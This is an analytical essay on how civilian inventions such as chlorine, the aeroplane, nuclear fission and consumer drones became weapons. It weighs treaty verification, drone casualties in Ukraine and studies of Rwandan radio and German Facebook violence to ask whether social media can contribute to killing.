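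The Manhattan Project needed so many people because the discovery of fission was far from a usable weapon. The United States had to produce the fissile material and design the bombs, but it attacked Hiroshima less than seven years after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment. Nuclear power stations did not appear until the 1950s. Fission is therefore a weaker example than the other five of a civilian technology becoming a weapon, since in 1939 it was a laboratory result with no civilian product.

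### How long it took

| Invention | Civilian starting point | First lethal use in war | Interval | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia synthesis | Fertiliser, 1909 | Explosives, about 1915 | About 6 years | Unknown share of at least 10 million soldiers |
| Industrial chlorine | Bleaching, 1780s | Ypres, April 1915 | About 130 years | About 1,000 at Ypres, and 90,000 from all gases in the war |
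| Insecticide research | Tabun, December 1936 | Iraqi attack, early 1984 | About 47 years | More than 300 in the first attack |
| Tracked farm tractor | Holt's test, November 1904 | Tanks at Flers, September 1916 | Nearly 12 years | No separate count |
| Aeroplane | First flight, December 1903 | First bombing in 1911, first certain deaths by August 1914 | 8 to 11 years | Hundreds of thousands in bombed cities |
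| Nuclear fission | Laboratory discovery, December 1938 | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Under 7 years | About 110,000 to 210,000 |

The insecticide row covers only nerve agents, so it leaves out the people murdered with Zyklon B.

The intervals range from about six years to more than a century, but some of the starting dates are debatable. For example, the interval for ammonia falls to about two years if it is measured from the Oppau factory instead of Haber's experiment.

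The time an invention took to become a weapon is more informative when counted from the point at which someone with influence took the military idea seriously. By that count, chlorine took only a few months, the tank just under two years and the atomic bomb about six. A New York schoolteacher named John Doughty had already proposed chlorine shells to the War Department in 1862, during the American Civil War, but the department did nothing about it. The German army of 1915 had a large chemical industry to draw on and was desperate to get past the trenches.

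An invention can go unused as a weapon for decades and then become one within months, once an army has a problem the invention can solve, so a long record of peaceful use is weak evidence that it will stay peaceful.

The people who saw an invention's military use were often civilians. Haber was an academic chemist, Szilard was a refugee physicist, and the Wrights approached governments themselves. Senior officers were often sceptical. Much of the German high command distrusted gas, and the British army showed little interest in the tank. Martin describes similar resistance to the machine gun, which commanders did not take seriously until well into the First World War. Such resistance can delay a weapon, but it did not stop any of these.

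### Five routes from civilian invention to weapon

The six inventions contributed to killing in different ways, and some did so in more than one.

1. People use the product as it is. German troops released ordinary industrial chlorine at Ypres, and the SS used a commercial pesticide in the gas chambers.
2. The invention carries a weapon. Aeroplanes carried bombs, and the tractor's tracks carried guns and armour across trenches. Consumer drones are a recent example.
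3. Its factories supply the war. Oppau made ammonia for explosives as well as fertiliser.
4. Knowledge from it leads to a new weapon. Schrader's work on insecticides led to nerve agents, and research on uranium led to the atomic bomb.
5. It coordinates people who fight. In the First World War, aircraft crews watched where shells were landing and signalled corrections to the gunners, often by radio.

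Several of the weapons depended on coordination, though none of the six inventions was mainly a means of coordinating. For example, Swinton wanted tanks to be able to communicate by telephone or wireless with each other and with their supporting troops, according to Weapons and Warfare.

Through the last three routes, an invention can help kill people without being immediately lethal itself. The ammonia from Oppau killed soldiers only after other factories had made it into explosives and gunners had fired the shells. An aircraft observer's correction to an artillery battery hurt nobody until the gunners acted on it.

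People could turn social media into a weapon, even though it cannot carry a bomb and its offices cannot produce explosives. Somebody could use an ordinary account, without changing the technology, to coordinate people and direct them towards a victim. What companies learn about predicting and influencing users might also help somebody design new methods of attack.

Martin also argues that governments can easily turn a large car plant to military work, partly because they can convert the machinery but mainly because a few people control the plant. A government can give those people contracts or take over the management in wartime. Many small workshops would be harder to redirect. The same may apply to social media. The German government found it convenient to deal with one company at Oppau, and a government that wanted to use social media for war would also have only a few companies to deal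 with.

### What the inventors expected

In a letter of June 1917, reproduced in Futility Closet's *Forward and Back* (2015), Orville Wright recalled that he and Wilbur had thought the aeroplane would make further wars "practically impossible". They thought governments would see that they could no longer win by surprise attack, and that no country would start a war with an equal if it could win only by wearing the enemy down. A French peace society had given the brothers medals for their invention.

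The Wright brothers had offered their aeroplanes for use in war, and Orville expected that use to keep the peace. By 1917 the European powers had been wearing each other down for almost three years, but he still told Harper's Magazine that the aeroplane would tend to make war impossible, according to HistoryNet.

That July he also forecast that 10,000 American aeroplanes would end the war within ten weeks, as Sunday Magazine's *Orville Wright Says 10,000 Airplanes Would End the War Within Ten Weeks* records. The war went on for another sixteen months, but the United States never had close to that many aeroplanes at the front, so his forecast went untested.

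Haber made a similar argument for gas. He called it humane because he thought it won battles mainly by breaking soldiers' nerve, so it could end the war sooner and save millions of men from artillery and machine guns. An American official, Benedict Crowell, agreed after the war, because only 3 or 4% of gas casualties died once armies had masks. But the war lasted another three and a half years after the gas attack at Ypres, and soldiers on both sides suffered from gas as well as shelling.

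Haber thought gas could shorten the war only if Germany won before its enemies developed protection and worse gases of their own, according to his biographer Margit Szöllösi-Janze, whom Friedrich and James quote. In 1917 he argued against using mustard gas unless Germany could win within a year. The army used it that July, British chemists identified it within days, and the French were producing their own a year later. A few people had warned Haber and the generals at the start that the Allies would retaliate with gas, but the generals ignored them.

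Rutherford was wrong about what was physically possible. His remark was about power, not bombs. It was reasonable given the methods physicists had in 1933, but it proved wrong because somebody discovered another method.

Decades later, an anonymous physicist whom Martin quotes made a smaller mistake of the same kind. He wrote his doctoral thesis on the hot, dense gas at the centre of stars, and concluded that the work could not help weapons designers because his calculations did not apply to an explosion. One of his examiners then told him that designers at the Livermore laboratory were using his calculations to check their computer models of a hydrogen bomb. They had started before he published the work. Astronomers, who he had hoped would use his correction, took three or four more years to adopt it.

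Schrader's own view is harder to judge. After the war he turned down a British offer to work on chemical weapons, and wrote that he wanted to improve nutrition rather than inflict "new wounds". He said his wartime work had never been what he wanted. That may be true, but according to Lockwood he understood the military importance of tabun when he reported it, and he kept developing nerve agents in the laboratory the army gave him.

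Other people foresaw some of these weapons well before the inventors built anything. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to use shells designed to spread poison gas. They also agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods, four years before the Wrights flew. Several major powers refused to renew that ban in 1907. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914, and Szilard read it shortly before he thought of the chain reaction.

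### Military inventions that became civilian

Military technology can also become civilian. The American defence department launched its first GPS navigation satellite in 1978 to guide its forces. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised to open the system to civilians. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Guided bombs now depend on satellite navigation, as do drivers, farmers and ambulance crews.

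Wartime gas research also had a small civilian benefit. Haber's institute measured how poisonous a gas was by multiplying its concentration by the time it took to kill. Friedrich and James note that this measure later helped people set early safety limits for hazardous substances in civilian life.

Military spending does not always lead to civilian uses. Martin reports that heavy American military spending on electronics after the Second World War led to few. Military spending can also steer civilian research. During the war, armies wanted fast-acting insecticides, above all DDT. Research on controlling pests with their natural enemies declined rapidly, and the preference for chemicals continued after the war.

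The internet, which social media depends on, grew out of a computer network that the American defence department funded. Its money also shaped the academic study of mass communication in the United States, especially between 1945 and 1960, decades before civilians invented social media. According to Martin, the armed forces were interested in psychological warfare, and the research they paid for was largely about how to dominate and manipulate mass audiences. Researchers often published the results later in academic journals, usually without mentioning who had paid for them.

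## Do most civilian technologies become weapons, and how fast?

Nobody seems to know what share of civilian inventions become weapons. Fertiliser chemistry, chlorine, insecticides, the tractor, the aeroplane and nuclear fission all did, but they appear in histories of war largely for that reason, so they don't show how common it is.

### What a list of famous cases can prove

To measure how often inventions become weapons, a researcher would have to list many inventions before knowing what became of each, then follow them for decades. Historians of weapons usually start with a weapon and trace its origins, so they miss the inventions that no army wanted and have little reason to write about the ones that armies tried and gave up.

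This selection problem can greatly distort the picture. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 1,000 inventions appear in a decade and 20 of them become important weapons. Someone who has read only about those 20 would think that inventions nearly always become weapons, when the true rate is 2%.

Estimates of speed have the same problem. The six inventions took between about 6 and 130 years to be used to kill people in war. Averages based on known weapons leave out any invention that armies will first use in, say, 2090, so they are probably too short.

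A single famous case shows that a technology built for peaceful purposes can become a weapon, but collecting more famous cases can't establish how likely this is for social media.

A fairer list would include technologies that did not become weapons. Around 2013, enthusiasts were buying small quadcopter drones, 3D printers, fitness trackers, smartwatches, action cameras and e-readers. Soldiers have found some use for most of them, though fitness trackers have also helped their enemies. In 2018 an Australian student noticed that a public map of joggers' routes showed the outlines of military bases. Only the quadcopter has led to a weapon that kills people in large numbers. One in six is not a reliable estimate of how often civilian technologies become weapons, because the list is short and anyone drawing it up today already knows that drones became weapons.

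### Military use and large-scale killing

If "becoming a weapon" means having some military use, nearly every technology qualifies. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) reports that the US government's lists of critical technologies over the last four decades have included almost every modern innovation that could help maintain American superiority. An earlier US government audit called such lists "too broad to adequately guide protection".

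Far fewer technologies kill on a large scale. Armies use refrigerators to preserve rations and blood supplies, but not as weapons. In September 2024 Israel killed dozens of people in Lebanon with pagers and walkie-talkies that it had packed with explosives, but the pager is unlikely to become a standard weapon.

Vaynman and Volpe studied only technologies that states have used as distinct weapons, or as platforms for weapons, since about 1760, and counted 24. We can't turn that into a rate, because the categories are very broad (all conventional explosives count as one) and some of the technologies, such as the torpedo, began as military projects.

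The list of weapons excludes components such as semiconductors, enabling technologies such as electricity, support such as the telegraph and railways, and methods of production. An army without any of these would kill far fewer people. A communication service is more likely to belong to this excluded group than to the list.

### When states can agree to limit a weapon

Vaynman and Volpe asked why states manage to limit some weapons and not others, given that nearly all weapons are related to civilian technology. They rated each technology on two measures.

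Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It is high if the two versions look different, are developed and deployed differently, and take a long time to convert from one to the other. When it is low, a state can cheat without hiding what it is doing, so other states will want inspections.

Integration is how deeply a technology is embedded in a country's civilian economy and its armed forces. It is high if the technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap. High integration makes inspections risky, because an inspector checking one weapon can learn about many other things.

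Long-range rockets and satellites show how the measures work, because their ratings changed in opposite directions. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the two kinds of rocket had become more distinct. Missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and still took off from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

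Early satellites had narrow purposes that American intelligence could identify, so the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in orbit did without special inspections. During the 1970s, human spaceflight turned towards space stations and other craft capable of many kinds of rendezvous in orbit. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Satellites also came to serve ordinary military forces and many industries, so inspections would have revealed much more. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. The Soviets wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it harmless.

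The United States and the Soviet Union signed a missile agreement in June 1979 while their anti-satellite talks were making no progress, so bad relations alone can't explain the difference. But a government that wants to keep a weapon may also complain about verification, because that sounds better than refusing to give it up.

Five of the 24 technologies changed rating over time, which gives 29 episodes. Adding up their results shows how often states reached any agreement at all:

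| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 of 2, including long-range rockets after 1970 | 16 of 16, including warships and artillery |
| Hard to distinguish | 3 of 6, including nuclear and chemical technology | 1 of 5, with no agreement on cyber weapons or recent drones |

States reached an agreement in all 18 episodes where distinguishability was high, though victors imposed three of those agreements on defeated countries. States reached an agreement in only 4 of the 11 episodes where it was low.

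The evidence for integration is weaker. Vaynman and Volpe rate chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same way, as niche in armies and widespread in the civilian economy, yet they put chemical technology in the low-integration group and biotechnology in the high one. Moving chemical technology to the high group would change the bottom row to 2 of 5 and 2 of 6, and the difference would almost disappear. Moving biotechnology to the low group instead would change the row to 4 of 7 and 0 of 4, and the difference would grow.

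An agreement also doesn't mean the killing stops. Artillery, machine guns and conventional explosives are in the group where states always reached agreements, and they have caused a large share of the deaths in modern wars. Many of the agreements only limited how many weapons a country could have or where it could keep them.

### How social media would rate

Vaynman and Volpe do not rate social media, which is outside their study because it is neither a weapon nor a platform for one. The ratings here use their criteria but are not theirs.

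Distinguishability looks low on all four counts. An influence operation (a covert campaign to change what a population believes or does) uses the same kinds of accounts, posts and adverts as a shop or a charity, and needs no special equipment. Its fake accounts are useful only while they look ordinary, and a genuine account can become part of the operation within minutes. The company that runs the service can see more than an outsider, such as where people log in from and which accounts act together, so the rating depends partly on who is looking.

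Civilian integration is high, because billions of people use social media and posting costs almost nothing. Military integration also seems high, though this rating is less certain. Armies use social media to recruit, study their enemies and influence the public. An inspector with full access could read the private messages of soldiers and officials, which few governments would allow. But the inspector would learn less about tanks this way than by inspecting a tank factory.

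These ratings put social media in the same group as cyber weapons. States have discussed limits on cyber weapons for decades without agreeing on any they could verify. Russia repeatedly proposed a treaty at the United Nations, and the United States opposed it. In 2021 all UN member states agreed on norms for state-sponsored cyberattacks, but Vaynman and Volpe note that the norms are not binding and include no way to check compliance.

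For technologies in this group, one proposal is to limit what states do instead of what they possess, but then other states can respond only after the damage is done. Governments can also control technology without a treaty. For example, a government can regulate a social media company on its own territory without letting in foreign inspectors.

### The consumer drone

The consumer drone is a good recent case for studying how fast civilian technologies become weapons, although it has the same selection problem as the other cases and its background is partly military. Israel used drones to find targets in Lebanon in 1982, and the United States armed its large Predator drones after the attacks of September 2001.

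Small, cheap drones owe more to hobbyists, who had flown radio-controlled models for decades, and to the smartphone industry, which made sensors, cameras and batteries light and cheap. Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian uses of drones as easy to distinguish before 2006, when American regulators issued the first commercial drone licence, and hard to distinguish after that. In January 2013 the Chinese company DJI released the Phantom, a quadcopter that beginners could fly out of the box.

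By 2014 the armed group Islamic State was using civilian drones to film positions it planned to attack. In October 2016, Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq shot down one of the group's small drones and took it back to their post. A bomb disguised as a battery exploded while they were examining the drone and killed two of them. This was one of the first known cases of an armed group killing people with a civilian drone. That winter Islamic State used quadcopters to drop grenades on soldiers in Mosul.

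Islamic State had to add only a grenade, plastic fins to make it fall straight, and a device to release it from the drone. The first deaths came less than four years after DJI released the Phantom, a shorter time than for any of the six earlier inventions. Islamic State also didn't need a state's factories, which nearly all the earlier weapons required.

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies used shop-bought quadcopters to find targets, correct artillery fire and drop grenades. They then turned to first-person-view (FPV) drones, which hobbyists had built for racing. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's camera, and can steer the drone through a doorway. Adding an explosive charge and a trigger turned a racing drone into a guided weapon costing a few hundred dollars. Engineers later added radios that resist jamming, and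 then fibre-optic cables, which nobody can jam. Most of these drones are no longer consumer products and come from factories that supply the war.

Ukraine's drone production has grown enormously, but the reported figures differ. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that the country was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). People had been sceptical when he first promised one million. A month before his July statement, a senior defence official had put output at four million a year, as Korshak (2026) reported in *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*. In November, RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* gave an estimate of 8 to 9 million FPV drones for the year.

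The officials may have been counting different things, such as capacity, output and deliveries. The trend is clearer than the total. Powers (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* that deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times as high as in the same period of 2025. That is a rise of about 270% in deliveries, not the 370% rise in production given in the title.

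### Civilian deaths from short-range drones

Short-range drones killed at least 395 civilians in Ukraine and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). Most of this harm came late in the period. The Kyiv Independent's *Relentless drone strikes cause over 3,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine* describes a surge in late 2023 and early 2024, and a doubling in July 2024.

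The toll has risen since then. The yearly figures below come from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026), the May and October 2026 figures from those months' editions of its *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict*, and the July figures from Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*.

| Period | Civilians killed | Civilians injured | Killed per month |
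|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 | 19 |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 | 48 |
| May 2026 | 64 | 539 | 64 |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 | 111 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | 68 |

Short-range drones killed 1,046 civilians in these periods alone. Global Issues' *Ukraine* (2026) reports that all weapons together have killed almost 18,000 civilians in Ukraine since February 2022. Short-range drones therefore account for at least 6% of civilian deaths, and certainly more, because the table leaves out most of 2026. In October they caused 19% of civilian casualties, while missiles and long-range drones caused 55%. The UN counts only cases it can verify and does not count soldiers, whom drones have almost certainly killed in far greater numbers.

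Some of these civilians might have died anyway, because an army without drones would probably have fired more shells. Between 2024 and 2025, deaths from short-range drones rose by 351 and from long-range weapons by 151, while deaths from everything else fell by 76. Drones may have replaced other weapons to some extent, but the fall is much too small to cancel out the rise. This is weak evidence, since the fighting also intensified in 2025.

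Drones, unlike shells, also let a pilot follow one person. In *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026), Danielle Bell, the head of the UN mission, said many people from frontline communities describe feeling hunted while shopping for food or walking their dogs. She had earlier said these drones had made many areas near the front effectively uninhabitable.

### What stops or reverses weaponisation

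The most reliable limit on turning inventions into weapons is probably that most of them make bad weapons. Germany bombed England from airships in the First World War, but the airships were large, slow and easy to shoot down, and air forces switched to aeroplanes. A bad weapon can become a good one, though. A German gunsmith probably invented the rifled barrel around 1520, and for three centuries people used rifles mostly for hunting and target shooting, because they were expensive and took too long to reload in battle. Engineers solved those problems in the nineteenth century, and the rifle became the standard infantry weapon.

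Treaties have sometimes reversed weaponisation. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but let states keep them. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention also banned possession of chemical weapons and sent inspectors into chemical plants, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the stockpiles that member states had declared. The chemical industry carried on as before, but the convention can't eliminate chlorine, because water companies and manufacturers need it. International investigators concluded that in 2018, more than four years after Syria joined the convention, its air force dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma and killed 43 people.

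The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also bans possession, but it has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

The effect of norms is harder to judge. The main armies in Europe kept large stocks of poison gas throughout the Second World War and did not use them in battle, even when they were losing. Fear of retaliation seems to have restrained them more than the norm against gas, though many people credit the revulsion that followed the First World War. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China, and neither victim could reply in kind. The norm also did not stop the Nazis from murdering people in gas chambers.

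Supplier controls work best when a weapon needs something scarce, as nuclear bombs do. They have largely failed with drones. In 1987 a group of states agreed to restrict exports of missiles, and of drones that could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A quadcopter that weighs about a kilogram is far below that limit, and by 2012 the rules covered only 7% of drone models, according to Vaynman and Volpe. The drone maker DJI also tried to limit military use. In 2017 it programmed its drones not to fly over parts of Iraq and Syria, and in April 2022 it suspended sales to both Russia and Ukraine. Users found ways around the software, and both armies kept buying the drones from dealers in other countries.

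Supplier controls might work better for social media than for drones. DJI has little power over a drone once somebody has bought it and changed its software. A social media company never hands over its product, so it can cut off an attacker if it notices the attack and wants to stop it.

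## Can a medium that only carries messages cause killing?

A broadcast or a post can contribute to a death only if somebody acts on it, so researchers have to estimate how many attacks would have happened without it.

The best statistical evidence that a medium has added to killing comes from radio in Rwanda in 1994. The main studies of social media measure hate crimes, most of which are not killings. They find an effect, but it seems to depend heavily on hostility people already felt.

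### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Between April and July 1994, extremists in Rwanda's government, army and militias organised the killing of at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority. Hundreds of thousands of civilians from the Hutu majority took part, many with machetes and clubs. The country's most popular radio station was Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which Hutu hardliners had founded the year before. It mixed pop music and gossip with calls to exterminate the Tutsi, whom its presenters called cockroaches. Presenters sometimes told listeners where to find particular people, or read out the number plates of cars in which people were fleeing.

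Comparing places that could receive RTLM with places that couldn't would be misleading, because its founders chose where to put the transmitters. The main one stood on a mountain in the north-west, where relatively few Tutsi lived, so there was less violence nearby for reasons unconnected with the radio.

Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, avoided this problem by using Rwanda's hills. RTLM had only two transmitters, and a ridge could block the signal to one village but not to its neighbour. He compared villages within the same commune, a small district, and adjusted for their altitude and distance from the transmitter. The remaining differences in reception were mostly due to the terrain in between, which is close to random. He measured participation by counting the people whom local courts later prosecuted for violence in each village.

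By his estimate, courts prosecuted 62 to 69% more people in a village with full reception than in a village with none. But few villages had full reception. In half the villages, the signal covered about a tenth of the area or less, so the effect on the whole country was much smaller.

Yanagizawa-Drott tested whether having any radio signal made people more violent or later prosecutions more likely. He looked at the government station, Radio Rwanda, which was much less extreme and reached a different set of villages, and found that its reception had no measurable effect. He also used a household survey from 1999 and 2000, which doesn't depend on the courts. Mothers in villages with better RTLM reception had lost more of their children, particularly sons, and men and boys were the main targets of the genocide.

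RTLM also seems to have increased violence in places its signal did not reach. Militia violence in a village was higher when more people within 10 kilometres had reception, even after allowing for the village's own signal. Killers interviewed after the genocide described militia members arriving in vehicles from the surrounding area and pressing local men to join in. Violence by ordinary civilians did not spread this way.

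### Working out RTLM's share

Yanagizawa-Drott used his estimates to calculate how many people would have taken part in the genocide if RTLM had never broadcast, and from that the share of participation attributable to the station. He did this separately for militias and for civilians acting outside them.

| | Militia violence | Individual violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prosecuted | 77,000 | 433,000 | 510,000 |
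| Share attributed to RTLM | 29.0% | 6.5% | 9.9% |
| People who took part because of RTLM | About 22,300 | About 28,100 | About 50,500 |
| People who would have taken part anyway | About 54,700 | About 404,900 | About 459,500 |

His own total is about 51,000, and the difference comes from rounding. He attributes about 16,000 of the militia members to spillovers from nearby villages and about 6,000 to reception in their own village.

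The total looks more precise than it is. More than half of it comes from individual violence, for which the evidence is weaker and passes only a lenient statistical test. The spillover estimate is also very uncertain, and the true effect could plausibly be about a quarter as large.

Estimating deaths from the number of participants requires another assumption. If deaths were proportional to prosecutions, RTLM caused roughly 50,000 deaths, a figure Yanagizawa-Drott calls speculative. That is somewhat more than the low estimate of deaths from the atomic bombing of Nagasaki.

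The number depends heavily on who did the killing. If militias had killed all 500,000 victims, their 29% share would give 145,000 deaths, and if they had killed nobody, the 6.5% share would give 32,500. Militias probably did most of the killing, which favours a higher figure. But fewer killers would not necessarily have meant proportionally fewer deaths, because each remaining killer might have killed more people.

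### Did people actually hear it?

Nobody recorded who listened to RTLM in 1994, so the hill study measures where people could have heard it. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, argues that this measure is a poor guide to who listened. About 34% of households owned a radio in 1991, but on Yanagizawa-Drott's map only about 20% of people had reception. Studies in Zambia and Kenya found that people carried radios to the fields and listened together in bars and shops, and there is some evidence that Rwandans did too. Much of Rwanda's farmland is on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then climbed down and told people what he had heard.

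These are good reasons to distrust the exact figure, but they don't necessarily make it too high. If people in villages without a signal often heard the broadcasts anyway, the two groups of villages were more alike than they appear on the map, and comparing them would usually understate any real effect. Danning's more worrying point is that errors in the map might follow a pattern. A government resettlement programme had moved many families to hillsides or valley bottoms, and if the terrain affected which of the two they chose, the map's errors could be correlated with violence.

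Danning also tested whether radio reception helps predict violence. He fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages, used it to predict participation in the rest, and repeated this many times. When two villages were compared at random, the model identified the one with more participation 64.4% of the time with the radio data and 64.5% without it.

That result is disappointing for the radio theory, but radio could have been a real cause and still add little to predictions, because most villages had similarly poor reception and other local differences had much larger effects. The test also seems to cover only a village's own reception, while most of the estimated effect on militias comes from neighbouring villages.

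Other researchers have compared whole communes. Nyseth Brehm, whose work Danning describes, found no significant link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing, although she had earlier found that killing started sooner in communes with more coverage. These comparisons lack the main advantage of the hill design, which is that it compares close neighbours.

The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed. Most said that local people had recruited them, often face to face, and that radio was not the main reason they joined. Straus also points out that RTLM's most extreme broadcasts came late, after most of the killing. In one commune that another researcher studied, the violence began nearly two weeks after the genocide started elsewhere, and only a day after the country's new president visited.

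Perpetrators have an incentive to blame whoever put pressure on them, and may not know what persuaded their recruiters. But Straus's interviews fit a 10% share fairly well. He thinks RTLM spurred on some hardliners, who then recruited others. If he is right, most participants could truthfully say that radio hadn't persuaded them, even though some of them would have stayed at home without it.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

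Around a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016, and some Germans responded with arson, assault and vandalism. In *Fanning the flames of hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2021) found that anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicted more crimes against refugees in towns with higher social media use than in otherwise similar towns.

The draft *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) describes the design in detail. It uses records of 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in 4,466 municipalities over 111 weeks. It measures how heated the national debate was by the number of posts mentioning refugees each week on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, and each town's exposure by the number of local people who had been active on that page.

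They then asked whether, when the number of posts went up, attacks rose more in towns with many AfD page users than in towns with few. This method accounts both for towns that always have more attacks and for national events that raise attacks everywhere by the same amount. Simply comparing towns, or comparing weeks, could account for only one of these.

Attacks did rise more in the towns with many page users. The link appeared for arson, assault and property damage, but not for incidents at demonstrations. Posts on the AfD page about other subjects, such as the European Union, did not predict attacks on refugees. The link was also weaker in weeks when people were paying attention to other events, such as the European football championship or the Brexit vote.

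About two thirds of the 3,335 incidents were property damage, and the records have no separate category for killings. Even if the findings are right, they show that social media can add to violence, not that it has caused deaths.

The main worry is that the towns with AfD page users may just be the towns where far-right activists live. Bad news about refugees could stir up those activists through television or talk in the pub, and the resulting attacks would be wrongly attributed to Facebook. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018) notes that the biggest spike in posts and attacks followed the assaults on women in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015. News of those assaults may have caused both.

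In the draft, Müller and Schwarz controlled for each town's AfD vote, its neo-Nazi vote and past neo-Nazi murders, and the estimate barely changed. It fell by about a quarter when they included all 29 control variables. This is only a partial answer, because activists can be more numerous or better organised than votes indicate.

Müller and Schwarz also tried a measure with no political content, based on people active on the Facebook page of Nutella, the chocolate spread. The idea is sensible because liking Nutella shouldn't have much to do with anyone's view of refugees, though critics made fun of the measure. But there was too little data, as they could find a home town for only about 22,000 of these users, an average of five per municipality.

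### What became of the 50% figure

In August 2018 the New York Times reported that attacks rose by about 50% wherever Facebook use per person was one standard deviation above the national average. A standard deviation measures how far places typically are from the average. The figure spread quickly, and many people took it to mean that Facebook had caused much of the violence.

That figure was already out of date. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* cites reports that the latest draft had lowered it to 35%. According to Fortune (2018), Müller and Schwarz updated the draft on the day the Times article came out. The 2019 draft still has 35%, and the abstract of the published article gives no percentage.

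The calculation behind the 35% shows how little it has to do with Facebook's share of the violence:

1. Take two cities one standard deviation apart in AfD page users, such as Bochum and Hannover. The gap is about 2.9 users for every 10,000 residents.
2. Compare a heated week with a quiet one. The heated week has about 123 more posts about refugees on the AfD page.
3. The model predicts that attacks will rise by more in the city with more page users. The extra rise is 0.013 attacks per 10,000 asylum seekers.
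4. The average across all towns and weeks is 0.038 attacks per 10,000 asylum seekers, and 0.013 is roughly 35% of that.

So the 35% is the extra increase in one kind of town when the debate intensifies. It also concerns users of a far-right party's Facebook page, although the Times described it as applying to Facebook use in general.

Müller and Schwarz also told the Times that the effect accounted for an estimated one tenth of all anti-refugee violence. According to Marginal Revolution, the paper should have begun with that number. One tenth of the 3,335 incidents in the data is about 330 over two years, most of them presumably property damage.

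### What happened when Facebook stopped working

Outages are a better test because they cut people off from Facebook without changing their politics or the national news. Müller and Schwarz found eight large Facebook outages that affected all of Germany. They also found 313 cases where a town had severe internet problems one week, and local activity on the AfD page fell in those weeks.

The link between posts and attacks disappeared in both kinds of outage. If Facebook contributed nothing, attacks should still have followed the national mood. In towns with severe internet problems, attacks were about 70% lower than average. Müller and Schwarz also ran 500 trials, each with 313 imaginary outages assigned at random, and 97% of the trials gave a weaker result than the real outages did.

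The local outages are weaker evidence than they seem. The data contain 3,335 incidents across almost 496,000 combinations of town and week. At that average rate, the 313 combinations with outages would have had only about two attacks, so a 70% fall could reflect just one or two fewer attacks. The national outages cover far more attacks, but there were only eight of them, and Facebook outages usually last hours, which is a short time to affect a whole week's violence.

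An earlier draft was also less clear about the local outages. Marginal Revolution quotes a statement in it that internet outages alone did not consistently reduce anti-refugee incidents. The two drafts may describe different versions of the calculation, but a finding that depends on such choices needs caution. Techdirt reports a related complaint from the statistician Dean Eckles that every robustness check in the 2018 draft supported the main result and none covered the outages. A good set of checks would include some in which the main result failed. The 2019 draft did add checks that used other definitions of a severe outage.

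There is also some doubt about what the outages prove. Beliefs formed over years wouldn't vanish in a week without internet, so the outages don't support the common fear that years of hateful posts slowly change what users believe. Marginal Revolution suggests that attackers use Facebook to organise, as they might once have used the telephone. That could be right, but an arsonist acting alone doesn't need to organise anything, and the link was missing for incidents at demonstrations, which do need organising. Alternatively, new angry posts might push a few people who are already hostile to act that week, which would explain the effects of both the outages and the football.

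Which of these is right matters little to the original argument, because an attack that somebody organised on Facebook, and would not have managed to organise without it, still belongs in Facebook's attributable share.

### Twitter, VKontakte and Germany's law on hateful posts

Müller and Schwarz (2023), in *From Hashtag to Hate Crime*, studied Twitter and hate crimes against Muslims in the United States. Counties with many Twitter users differ from other counties in many other ways, so the researchers needed differences in Twitter use that were closer to chance. They used the 2007 South by Southwest festival, where Twitter gained many of its early users. Those people took the service home, and their counties tended to have more users years later.

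Counties where Twitter use was higher for this reason had a sizeable increase in anti-Muslim hate crimes after the 2016 presidential primaries. Donald Trump's tweets about Muslims also predicted more xenophobic tweets by his followers, more mentions of Muslims on cable news and more hate crimes over the following days.

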